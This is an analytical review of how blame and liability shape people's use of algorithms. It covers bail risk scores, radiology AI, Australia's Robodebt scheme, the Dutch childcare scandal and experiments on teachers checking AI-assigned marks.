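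AI can mark possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Soleymanjahi, Rajashekar and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys of doctors and other staff. In the four surveys that asked about accountability for a misdiagnosis, an average of 38% of respondents were concerned, but the figure ranged from 12% to 85%. Because there were so few surveys and their results differed so much, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 73%.

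The 85% came from a British survey of 104 people, and the 12% from a group of 16 at an American centre, which would be just two people. Different clinical settings and familiarity with AI may explain some of the gap. The American doctors had little concern about accountability, yet they switched the AI on in only 52% of colonoscopies during the trial there, so something else must have kept it off in many of the others. Across eight surveys that asked about interest, including some not among the four above, 80% of respondents wanted to use AI or were satisfied with it.

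There is good evidence that clinicians worry about liability, but little evidence that the worry keeps AI out of hospitals. Bettelheim reports that hospitals already use AI extensively to analyse medical images. The fear seems more likely to affect how doctors use the software. It could also slow the adoption of autonomous reading, in which no radiologist looks at some or all of the scans, because the hospital or the software company would have no radiologist to share the blame. Bernstein's experiments didn't test that arrangement.

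Insurance terms would be a better guide than interviews, because insurers have to price the risk. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that policies excluding AI are spreading in general liability and professional cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI. But these reports are about business insurance in general. If malpractice insurers started charging radiologists more for using AI, or for working without it, that would be much stronger evidence of an effect on deployment.

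American doctors are trying to shift liability away from themselves. In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It also criticises indemnification clauses in software contracts, which can make the customer cover the vendor's losses. In November the association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

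Such a shield might make more doctors willing to use AI, but its effect would depend heavily on its wording. A law that covered only harm caused by an AI's mistakes would protect a radiologist who followed a false alarm but not one who overruled a correct flag, which is the decision that mock jurors punished. It would therefore give doctors one more reason to agree with the software.

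## Bail judges and the algorithm as cover

Mock jurors were easier on a radiologist who agreed with the software than on one who overruled it. Many American bail judges also see an algorithm's assessment before they decide, and following it may protect them in a similar way, because they can point to it if a defendant they release commits a crime.

### The mistake nobody sees

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and whether they have to put up money first. In August 2018, Keith White faced drug, gun and traffic charges in Fayette County, Kentucky. The judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay it, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay (2025) tells his story in *Who decides?* and notes that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

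Judges are supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe, so the decision is mostly a prediction. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime or misses court, but nobody finds out when she jails someone who would have done neither, because the defendant had no chance to show it. In the threshold model, a mistake's visibility depended on whether a human or a machine made it, but here it depends on the kind of mistake. This gives a judge who worries about her reputation a reason to be too strict.

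Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, writes this as a comparison of two expected costs. The judge releases the defendant without money bail if

p_m × c_m < p_d × c_d

Here p_m is the chance that the released defendant commits a crime or misses court, and c_m is the blame the judge gets for it. On the other side, p_d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and c_d is the harm to the judge from that detention. Albright assumes that c_m and c_d are purely reputational. A judge who sets money bail gets no blame if the defendant pays it and then commits a crime, because being strict looks right in hindsight.

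As a made-up example, suppose half of defendants can't pay bail, and the judge gives a detention a weight of 10 and the blame for a bad release a weight of 100. Setting money bail then has an average weight of 5, so she releases only people with less than a 5% chance of misconduct. If following a recommendation removed 40% of the blame for a bad release, she would release people with less than about an 8% chance, even though she had learned nothing new about them.

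### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Albright tested this in Kentucky, which already scored defendants with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. State staff had built the checklist by fitting a statistical model to old cases. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer described the case to a judge by phone within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail. The officer could mention the risk level but not the score, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

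A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". The scoring stayed the same, and only the recommendation was new. On paper this was a big change, because about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk and judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail.

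Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She first compared changes in decisions for the low and moderate group, which got the recommendation, with changes for the high-risk group, which didn't. If judges had become more lenient for some general reason, such as crowded jails, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but they didn't. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the low and moderate group relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50% on the original 31%.

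She also compared defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law, defendants just on the moderate side were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of that gap had other causes, because the person with 13 points also had a "moderate" label instead of a "high" one and was less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges released 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so this was an increase of about 40% over that rate.

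Both estimates could be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have responded to hearing the level for the first time. To see how common that was, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect near the moderate-high line to 4.6–6.2 points, or 30–40%. She couldn't make the same correction for the whole group, so the 50% is an upper bound.

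The main weakness is that the "before" period lasted less than three months, so the estimates of the old gaps are imprecise, including the one the 80% depends on. Still, the jump in June 2011 is large and appears at every score from 0 to 13.

### Why Albright thinks the reason was blame

Judges already had the risk level, so a recommendation that only passed on information should have made little difference to them. Albright also checked minor charges against people with no risk points, whose low risk should have been obvious to a judge. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, from 66%. She concludes that the recommendation probably made a visible mistake less damaging for judges, because some of the blame could now go to the legislature.

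She has a few anecdotes that fit. Judges in New York have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment.

But the Kentucky records contain nothing about blame, what judges were thinking, or even what the officer and the judge discussed on the phone. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should do what the legislature wanted. Having to give a reason for money bail also makes it slightly more trouble to set, which could matter in a call that lasts a few minutes. The study supports the claim that recommendations do more than inform judges, but it is much weaker evidence that blame explains their effect.

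It's also unclear how much the algorithm mattered, because any cover the judges had came from a law. Albright cites earlier research on sentencing guidelines, in which judges' sentences moved with the error when officials miscalculated the recommended sentence. Those recommendations had an effect without any machine learning. A Kentucky law that recommended release for anyone with fewer than two previous convictions might have worked just as well as the algorithm.

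### Judges before an election

If judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, they should follow them more when they have more to lose. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using competitive partisan judicial elections. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions returned to normal shortly after it. The rate of crimes and missed court dates before trial hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have done little for public safety.

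This is closer to direct evidence of blame avoidance than anything in the Kentucky data, because the judges' decisions changed when their exposure to blame did. But when a judge detains a high-risk defendant before an election, the algorithm's recommendation supports her decision, and a person in jail can't commit a crime that her opponent could use in advertising. She might have been just as strict without an algorithm. A recommendation to release would be a better test, because following it protects the judge from criticism for overriding the algorithm but exposes her to criticism if the defendant commits a crime.

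Following the algorithm more often could still be an improvement if judges are bad at knowing when to overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the same three researchers, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode an algorithm that recommended release or detention. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the court's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict ones would have jailed, so their cases help to show how such people behave. The researchers then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. They matched the share because a judge who prefers to release more people isn't necessarily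 worse at telling who is dangerous.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on information unavailable to the algorithm, such as mental health and whether the defendant had any money. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

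The weaker judges also became much more likely to detain other defendants who looked low-risk after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been charged with a serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a failure to ignore irrelevant events. Albright suggests that blame could also play a role, since a violent case in the news makes the next lenient decision riskier for the judge. Both explanations could be true, and it is hard to separate them with the data.

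### Overriding to look skilled

People who need cover have a reason to follow an algorithm too often. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) describes how people may also follow it too rarely, because someone who always agrees with the software looks replaceable.

In his model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. Half the workers are skilled and forecast better than the algorithm, and the other half forecast worse. Workers know which kind they are, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and eventually the outcome, and uses them to judge how likely it is that the worker is skilled. The worker only wants that judgement to be as favourable as possible.

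The company would do best if skilled workers always used their own judgement and unskilled ones always copied the algorithm. But then only skilled workers would ever disagree with it, so disagreeing would prove that a worker was skilled even if the worker's forecast turned out to be wrong. Every unskilled worker would want to disagree too. Weitzner shows that this arrangement can't last. He also shows that in the only outcome where the manager can still learn something from forecasts, unskilled workers sometimes copy the algorithm and sometimes override it. Their overrides make disagreement weaker evidence of skill, and the risk of being wrong is then just large enough to stop them from overriding more often.

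In Weitzner's example, unskilled workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and skilled workers 62%. If everyone did what was best for the company, its forecasts would be right 61% of the time. But in the model, unskilled workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it, so the forecasts are right 58.5% of the time. That is worse than the algorithm alone and almost exactly what the workers would achieve without it. A company that expects this has little reason to pay for the algorithm, so workers' concern for their reputations could keep companies from adopting it at all.

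One remedy would be to hide the algorithm's forecast from the manager, who then couldn't tell when a worker had overridden it. Weitzner doubts this is practical, because whoever maintains the algorithm will want to see what it produces.

Weitzner cites the 90% of judges as consistent with his model, though he accepts that some of them may be making mistakes. Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates. This also fits the model, since in his example the unskilled workers imitate the skilled ones almost perfectly. But the unskilled workers in the model know they are worse than the algorithm. A judge who believes she is better than the algorithm would override it just as often even if she gave no thought to her reputation, and this explanation seems at least as likely.

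The model also assumes that outcomes are visible, which isn't always true in bail. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release and jails the defendant, nobody can check whether she was right. The model is probably a better fit for an analyst whose boss is wondering whether the software could do the job than for an elected judge, who can't easily be replaced by a checklist but could lose her job over one terrible release.

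### Whether the public accepts the excuse

An algorithm protects a judge from blame only if people accept it as an excuse. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether they do in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, using two preregistered experiments on three representative samples of Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison, and the judge either agreed or disagreed.

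The first experiment had 2,765 participants in two samples. With blame rescaled to 100 points, they blamed the judge about 9 points more when she had agreed with the algorithm than when she had decided alone, and about 6 points more when she had overruled it. Participants also blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Whether the advice came from a person or a machine made no clear difference. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but smaller, and could have been due to chance. Neither experiment provided evidence that following the algorithm protects a judge from blame.

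Some participants seem to have felt that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up part of her job. One commented that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this feeling accounts for about two thirds of the small effect of agreeing, though they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33% more than people with the least, a difference the average obscures. The high-trust group was a minority, so judges who overrule an algorithm may risk extra blame from only part of the public. Mock jurors may have been harsher on radiologists because a brain bleed is already there on the scan, while a judge can only guess at a future crime.

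These results don't contradict Albright's explanation, which depends on the blame judges expect. Very few judges will ever release someone who goes on to kill, so most never find out how the public would treat the excuse. They do hear about cases like the one in Milwaukee. A judge also has less reason to worry about the average survey respondent than about a newspaper or an election opponent, who could attack her for ignoring a high risk score. And she may feel better about a bad outcome if she followed the recommendation, whatever anyone else thinks.

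The experiments also left out parts of the Kentucky judges' situation. Those judges got their recommendation from the legislature, and blaming the law might be a better excuse than blaming a computer. The experiments used a news story about probation, and the mistake was always a release, because a story can't convincingly show that a jailed man would not have committed a crime. Ozer and colleagues found no effect on whether people would vote for the judge, which makes judges' caution before elections look excessive, at least as a response to ordinary voters.

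### Managers and delegators

By controlling what a machine protects people from, researchers can test in the laboratory whether people use it to avoid blame. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast sales of walking frames. Each received a forecast from a marketing expert or an AI and could adjust it. This advice was deliberately poor, produced with a method that doesn't suit growing sales. Managers whose final forecast missed by more than 10% had to justify themselves in writing to the board, but in half of the versions, those who left the advice unchanged were exempt.

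As the researchers expected, managers adjusted a human expert's bad forecast less when they could blame the expert for a miss. The average adjustment was 2.8%, compared with 5.1% when managers would have to answer for the miss themselves. With the AI, being able to shift the blame didn't reduce the adjustment, which averaged 6.0%, compared with 5.2% when managers would have to answer for a miss. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that a superior would let them blame an AI. Managers who felt more comfortable dealing with the AI adjusted its forecast less, closer to how they treated the human expert's. The groups were small, with only 23 managers in one of them, and the difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

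People may be able to shift blame onto a machine, even though they doubt it. For *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would decide another participant's bonus. For half of them the substitute was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to be exactly as accurate. The people whose bonuses were at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

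When the bonus was lost, people who had relied on the algorithm received about €0.44 more than people who had relied on themselves. People who had handed the task to another person received only €0.10 more, which could easily be chance. This is fairly weak evidence that machines give better cover than people, because the first difference was barely statistically significant and the researchers didn't test the two against each other. Participants also didn't take much advantage of the cover an algorithm might give. About 56% handed the task to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could also be chance. Their choice to delegate depended more on how many puzzles they thought they had got wrong.

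Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested whether people hand unpleasant decisions to an algorithm to avoid blame. They expected people to delegate more often when deciding whom to dismiss than when deciding whom to promote. Among 288 students and young professionals, 25% delegated dismissals and 21% delegated promotions, which is not a reliable difference. Seeing the algorithm's errors beforehand had a larger effect, cutting the share who delegated from 30% to 15%, much as in the 2015 forecasting experiments. Any wish to avoid blame was weaker than people's reluctance to use the algorithm.

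Kentucky's judges did not have that choice, because the state had already put the checklist into every bail call. The wish for cover may therefore lead people to follow an existing algorithm more than it leads them to choose one. Organisations can also drop an algorithm when they are criticised for it. Ozer and colleagues report that several jurisdictions have ended or declined contracts for COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk, and PredPol, which predicts where police should patrol, after public scrutiny of the tools' accuracy and bias.

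## Office tasks and benefit decisions, where errors are harder to see

Kentucky's judges had to hear the checklist's result, but many other professionals can choose when to use AI. Those interviewed by Yu and colleagues accepted it most readily for office work. One interviewee in medicine was far more open to AI that simplified administration than to AI that made decisions affecting patients. Another said most models already in use dealt with "low-stakes problems such as resource utilization or administrative work".

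People may prefer to use AI for these tasks because mistakes there bring little blame. That would fit the idea that avoiding blame leads people to use AI in poorly watched settings. But a task that is low-stakes for the person using the tool can be high-stakes for someone else.

### What professionals hand to AI

Yu and colleagues identified four factors in whether professionals choose to use AI: their background, their view of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others, such as employers and clients. One use they compared across fields was e-discovery, in which software finds relevant material in a large collection of documents or data. Interviewees described it as useful in journalism, law and the public sector, but said that doctors seldom used such tools to review patient histories. The researchers suggest that a research mistake might earn a journalist or public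 health worker only a mild reprimand, while a doctor has to think about malpractice.

Law and radiology don't fit this explanation, and a large enough saving seems to outweigh the risk of blame. A lawyer whose software misses an important document can face serious legal consequences, and entering a client's information into a chatbot may breach confidentiality. Lawyers use e-discovery software anyway, partly because it makes their work cheaper and lets firms take on more clients. Hospitals use AI extensively on medical images even though radiologists worry about lawsuits.

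Some tasks also suit AI because the user can easily check the result. One public health interviewee was comfortable asking for a spreadsheet formula, because a wrong one doesn't work when you type it in. Being easy for the user to check is different from visibility in the threshold model. A user who spots an error immediately can fix it before it does harm, which makes the tool more attractive. The user may get the blame if other people discover the error later. Office work also includes benefit letters, and a wrong one can look normal to the person who sends it.

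The preference for office work has other explanations. Yu and colleagues looked at ten earlier papers on why organisations adopt AI. All ten mentioned problems with data, five a lack of suitable governance or regulation, and four saving money or time. Administrative work produces plenty of digital records, and regulators are probably more likely to approve automating it than automating treatment. Capability matters too, and one interviewee compared AI's social media posts to the work of an intern.

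The interviews are too limited to separate these explanations. All the interviewees were in the United States, and only two came from law. Everyone had some experience with AI, so the study probably missed the people most opposed to it. The interviews took place between October 2023 and October 2024, and the models have improved greatly since. A better test would compare how often organisations adopt AI for tasks that offer similar savings but differ in who would notice a mistake.

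*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites a 2020 survey in which nearly half of the US federal agencies examined had experimented with AI. The paper also lists decisions about government benefits among the existing uses. Although this is administrative work, a mistake can leave someone without money for rent.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm an administrative system can do. The government used it from 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people shouldn't have received. The scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. The Royal Commission that investigated it called the automation "extremely rigid" because it could only follow rules people had coded, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

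How much benefit a person could receive depended on their income in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered. It then calculated what the person should have received if they had earned that average every fortnight.

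Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops working to study. She receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the second half, and truthfully declares that she has no income. To keep the example simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200 a fortnight. With 13 fortnights in each half of the year, the calculation is

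average income = (13 × $2,000) / 26 = $1,000

benefit at that income = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100

supposed debt = 13 × ($500 − $100) = $5,200

In an invented example, the government demands $5,200 from a woman who owes nothing, and a 10% penalty could add another $520. The example follows a real pattern. Deanna Amato, who took the government to court in 2019, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment. She describes this in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission.

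Averaging a person's income works only if that income hardly changes. Whiteford found that incomes were this stable for about 5% of people with earnings on the main unemployment or student payment, and for less than 3% of those on youth payments. The government should have been able to predict the false debts without knowing anything about software.

### What the computer changed

The department had matched income records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the Commission's overview, explains that when records didn't match, a compliance officer used to review the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, whereas after September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

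Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online phase of the scheme.

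The department had also run a manual version in 2015 that relied on the same income data, so the bad rule didn't depend on automation. But automation let the department apply the rule to far more people, and it removed the officer who might have noticed that a student had no job. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and sending out debts during the online phase.

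### Complaints that didn't stop it

News reports of plainly wrong debts were widespread by December 2016 and January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the responsible minister in December 2016 to explain how averaging produced these debts. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the beginning of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

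Part of the reason may be that each false debt looked like the recipient's own mistake. A debt notice implied that the person had misreported their income, and ministers maintained they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who didn't deserve it. The notices didn't explain the calculation, so recipients had trouble showing what was wrong with it. In terms of the threshold model, people had noticed the errors, but the government kept them from tracing the errors to its own rule, so the blame fell on recipients.

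Officials had several chances to correct this. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because averaging couldn't prove that anyone owed money. The department fixed those cases but kept using averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018, outside lawyers gave the government draft advice that averaging was not a permissible way to work out someone's entitlement. Officials never had the advice finalised and didn't act on it.

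In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the scheme's system calculated debts accurately from the information available. The department had contributed a good deal to the report. Ministers then used this human assessment as proof that the scheme was legal, much as a bail judge might point to a risk score.

In 2019 two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. Then the government's most senior legal adviser advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and the government settled the second case, Amato's. The court declared that her debt had no valid basis, and the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

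### When the blame arrived

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to the Federal Court's most recent judgment on the scheme (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The government collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts.

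A first settlement, approved in 2021, added $112 million. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge found that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought a massive "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy.

Evidence at the Royal Commission later showed that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It also showed that the 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and wrongly said that the way officials assessed income wouldn't change. The claimants' lawyers reopened the settlement and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who knowingly or recklessly abuse their power. In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved another $475 million in compensation.

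Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. The average share is about $3,500 after deducting the $35 million that the court awarded to the company funding the case. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could wait 12 years. No payment can make up for the harm to some families. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

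Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which seems to include the $1.763 billion in false debts. The two settlements cost up to about $660 million without those debts, counting legal and administrative costs. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The blame was heavy, but it came too late to be much of a deterrent. The minister who agreed to develop the scheme did so in February 2015, more than eight years before the Commission reported. By then another party was in power. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, its Attorney-General, Rowland, blamed the "disastrous policies of the former Liberal government" for the harm. Delay works much like low visibility in the threshold model. A minister who sees a one in ten chance that the blame will arrive while it can still hurt their career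 may count only a tenth of it, and taxpayers pay the compensation in any case.

The inquiry and the courts mostly blamed ministers and officials, but some people seem to have blamed AI, which the scheme didn't use. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, who objected that the failures came from human decisions applied at scale. The Royal Commission also warned that more sophisticated systems could do even more damage, because their errors would be harder to trace. Robodebt's arithmetic could be checked with a calculator, and it still took until 2019 to stop the scheme.

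Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would help people trace such errors sooner. The commission said departments should tell the public when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules. It also said the tribunal's replacement should publish important first-level decisions on social security. The government accepted all the recommendations, though some only in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

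### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In a similar scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded years of payments back over small paperwork mistakes. Robodebt's software calculated the debts, but the Dutch authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk and select which ones its staff should check. The model's inputs included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials still made the decisions, so a parent had little chance of discovering that a risk score had started the investigation.

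The political consequences were quicker and more dramatic than in Australia. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, though an election was only two months away and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government. It is also unclear how much of the blame was for the model, since the strict repayment rules would have ruined families however the authority had picked them.

### Whether an algorithm protects the agency

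The evidence so far suggests that a public body can't escape responsibility by handing decisions to an algorithm, at least once people know what happened. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person.

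This differs from Hidalgo's finding that people judged unfair machines less harshly than unfair humans. Both findings can be true, because Hidalgo's participants judged the act and the Dutch participants judged the organisation. People might judge a biased program less harshly than a biased official and still hold the agency responsible for both. Memories of the childcare scandal may also have made Dutch participants less willing to excuse an agency.

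Participants in the experiment assigned the agency more responsibility when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy its software, even if its own staff would build something better or understand their own system more fully. The participants knew about the discrimination, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an agency avoids blame because nobody finds out.

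People's tolerance also depends on what they compare the algorithm with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries, who rated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring. Half rated AI first and half rated human recruiters first. Those who rated human recruiters first saw AI as less of a problem, while those who rated AI first became more critical of humans. The university doesn't give the size of either effect, and the questions were about expected bias, not a mistake that had already happened.

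Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that supporters of AI could exploit this by emphasising human failings instead of showing that their system is fair. But comparing a system with human staff can be legitimate, because we can't judge whether automation made an agency worse without knowing how many mistakes its staff made before. The comparison would hardly have helped the government in the case of Robodebt, since its officers used to investigate a mismatch before raising a debt.

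### One agency's failure and another's reputation

A scandal can also affect agencies that had nothing to do with it. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, many of whom read news stories about a failure in public services. In one story, based on a real case, Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get it wrong too.

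On a 7-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample judging another benefit, and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Participants seemed to think algorithms were much more alike than people are. When the researchers explained that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, the gap shrank, with averages of 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person.

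The ratings measure expectations of failure, not blame, and the participants' reasoning may be reasonable. One bad employee in Arkansas is weak evidence about an employee in Kentucky, but the two states might well buy similar software. Longoni and colleagues think this is unlikely because agencies either build their own systems or use a variety of suppliers, but a reader of a short news story wouldn't know that.

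This means that when an agency uses a bad system, it also damages the reputation of other agencies, including those whose systems work well. The first agency therefore has too little reason to be careful, and the others may avoid useful software because of a failure that wasn't theirs.

People who need help may also be harmed. Participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, then rated their willingness to apply for benefits if their own state used the same kind of decision-maker. Those who read about the algorithm were less willing, by about half a point on a 7-point scale for disability benefits and by a full point for cash assistance to families, which was tested on parents and expectant parents. The applications were imagined, but if people react the same way in real life, some will go without money they are entitled to. An agency that counted only wrong decisions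 would miss this harm, because someone who never applies doesn't get a decision.

In another study, the effect disappeared when the algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Participants read that an algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits in Michigan, then rated the chance of a wrong decision in Ohio. The average rating was 5.39 if Ohio's algorithm would decide alone, but 4.30 if it would only assist a person. Participants who had read about a human's failure and then rated another human gave an average rating of 4.60. They did not know how carefully the person in Ohio would check the algorithm's work, so an agency might reassure people just as much with an official who approved every calculation without looking at it.

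## Human approval of machine decisions in exam grading and military targeting

People may be more comfortable with a benefits algorithm when an official makes the final decision, but this protects claimants only if the official catches the algorithm's mistakes. Researchers can test whether officials catch them by planting mistakes for them to find.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, and a checklist showing which of its five parts were right. The mark was either too harsh, because four parts were right and the work deserved 8, or too lenient, because only one part was right and it deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the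 mark came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked what mark the work should get.

The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off.

| Planted mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for factors such as the teacher's subject and county, and 0.2 points, or about 14%, without adjustment. For lenient marks, thinking that an AI had given the mark made no reliable difference to how much teachers corrected it.

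But teachers left much of the error uncorrected under either label. Even when they thought a colleague had done the marking, they left almost half of the harsh error and nearly two thirds of the lenient one, although they had a checklist that gave the answer. These averages don't show how many teachers corrected the mark. An average of 1.5 could mean that half of them fixed it completely and half did nothing, or that everyone moved halfway. Some teachers may also have had their own view of what the work was worth, although the effect of the AI label remained when the researchers moved the fair mark a point up or down.

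Teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology deferred most clearly to the AI's harsh marks. The effect was small, and possibly zero, among older teachers and those who taught science or maths. The estimates are too imprecise to show that all these groups differ, but they give no reason to think that people comfortable with technology are better at checking AI decisions.

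Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader, even when its mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

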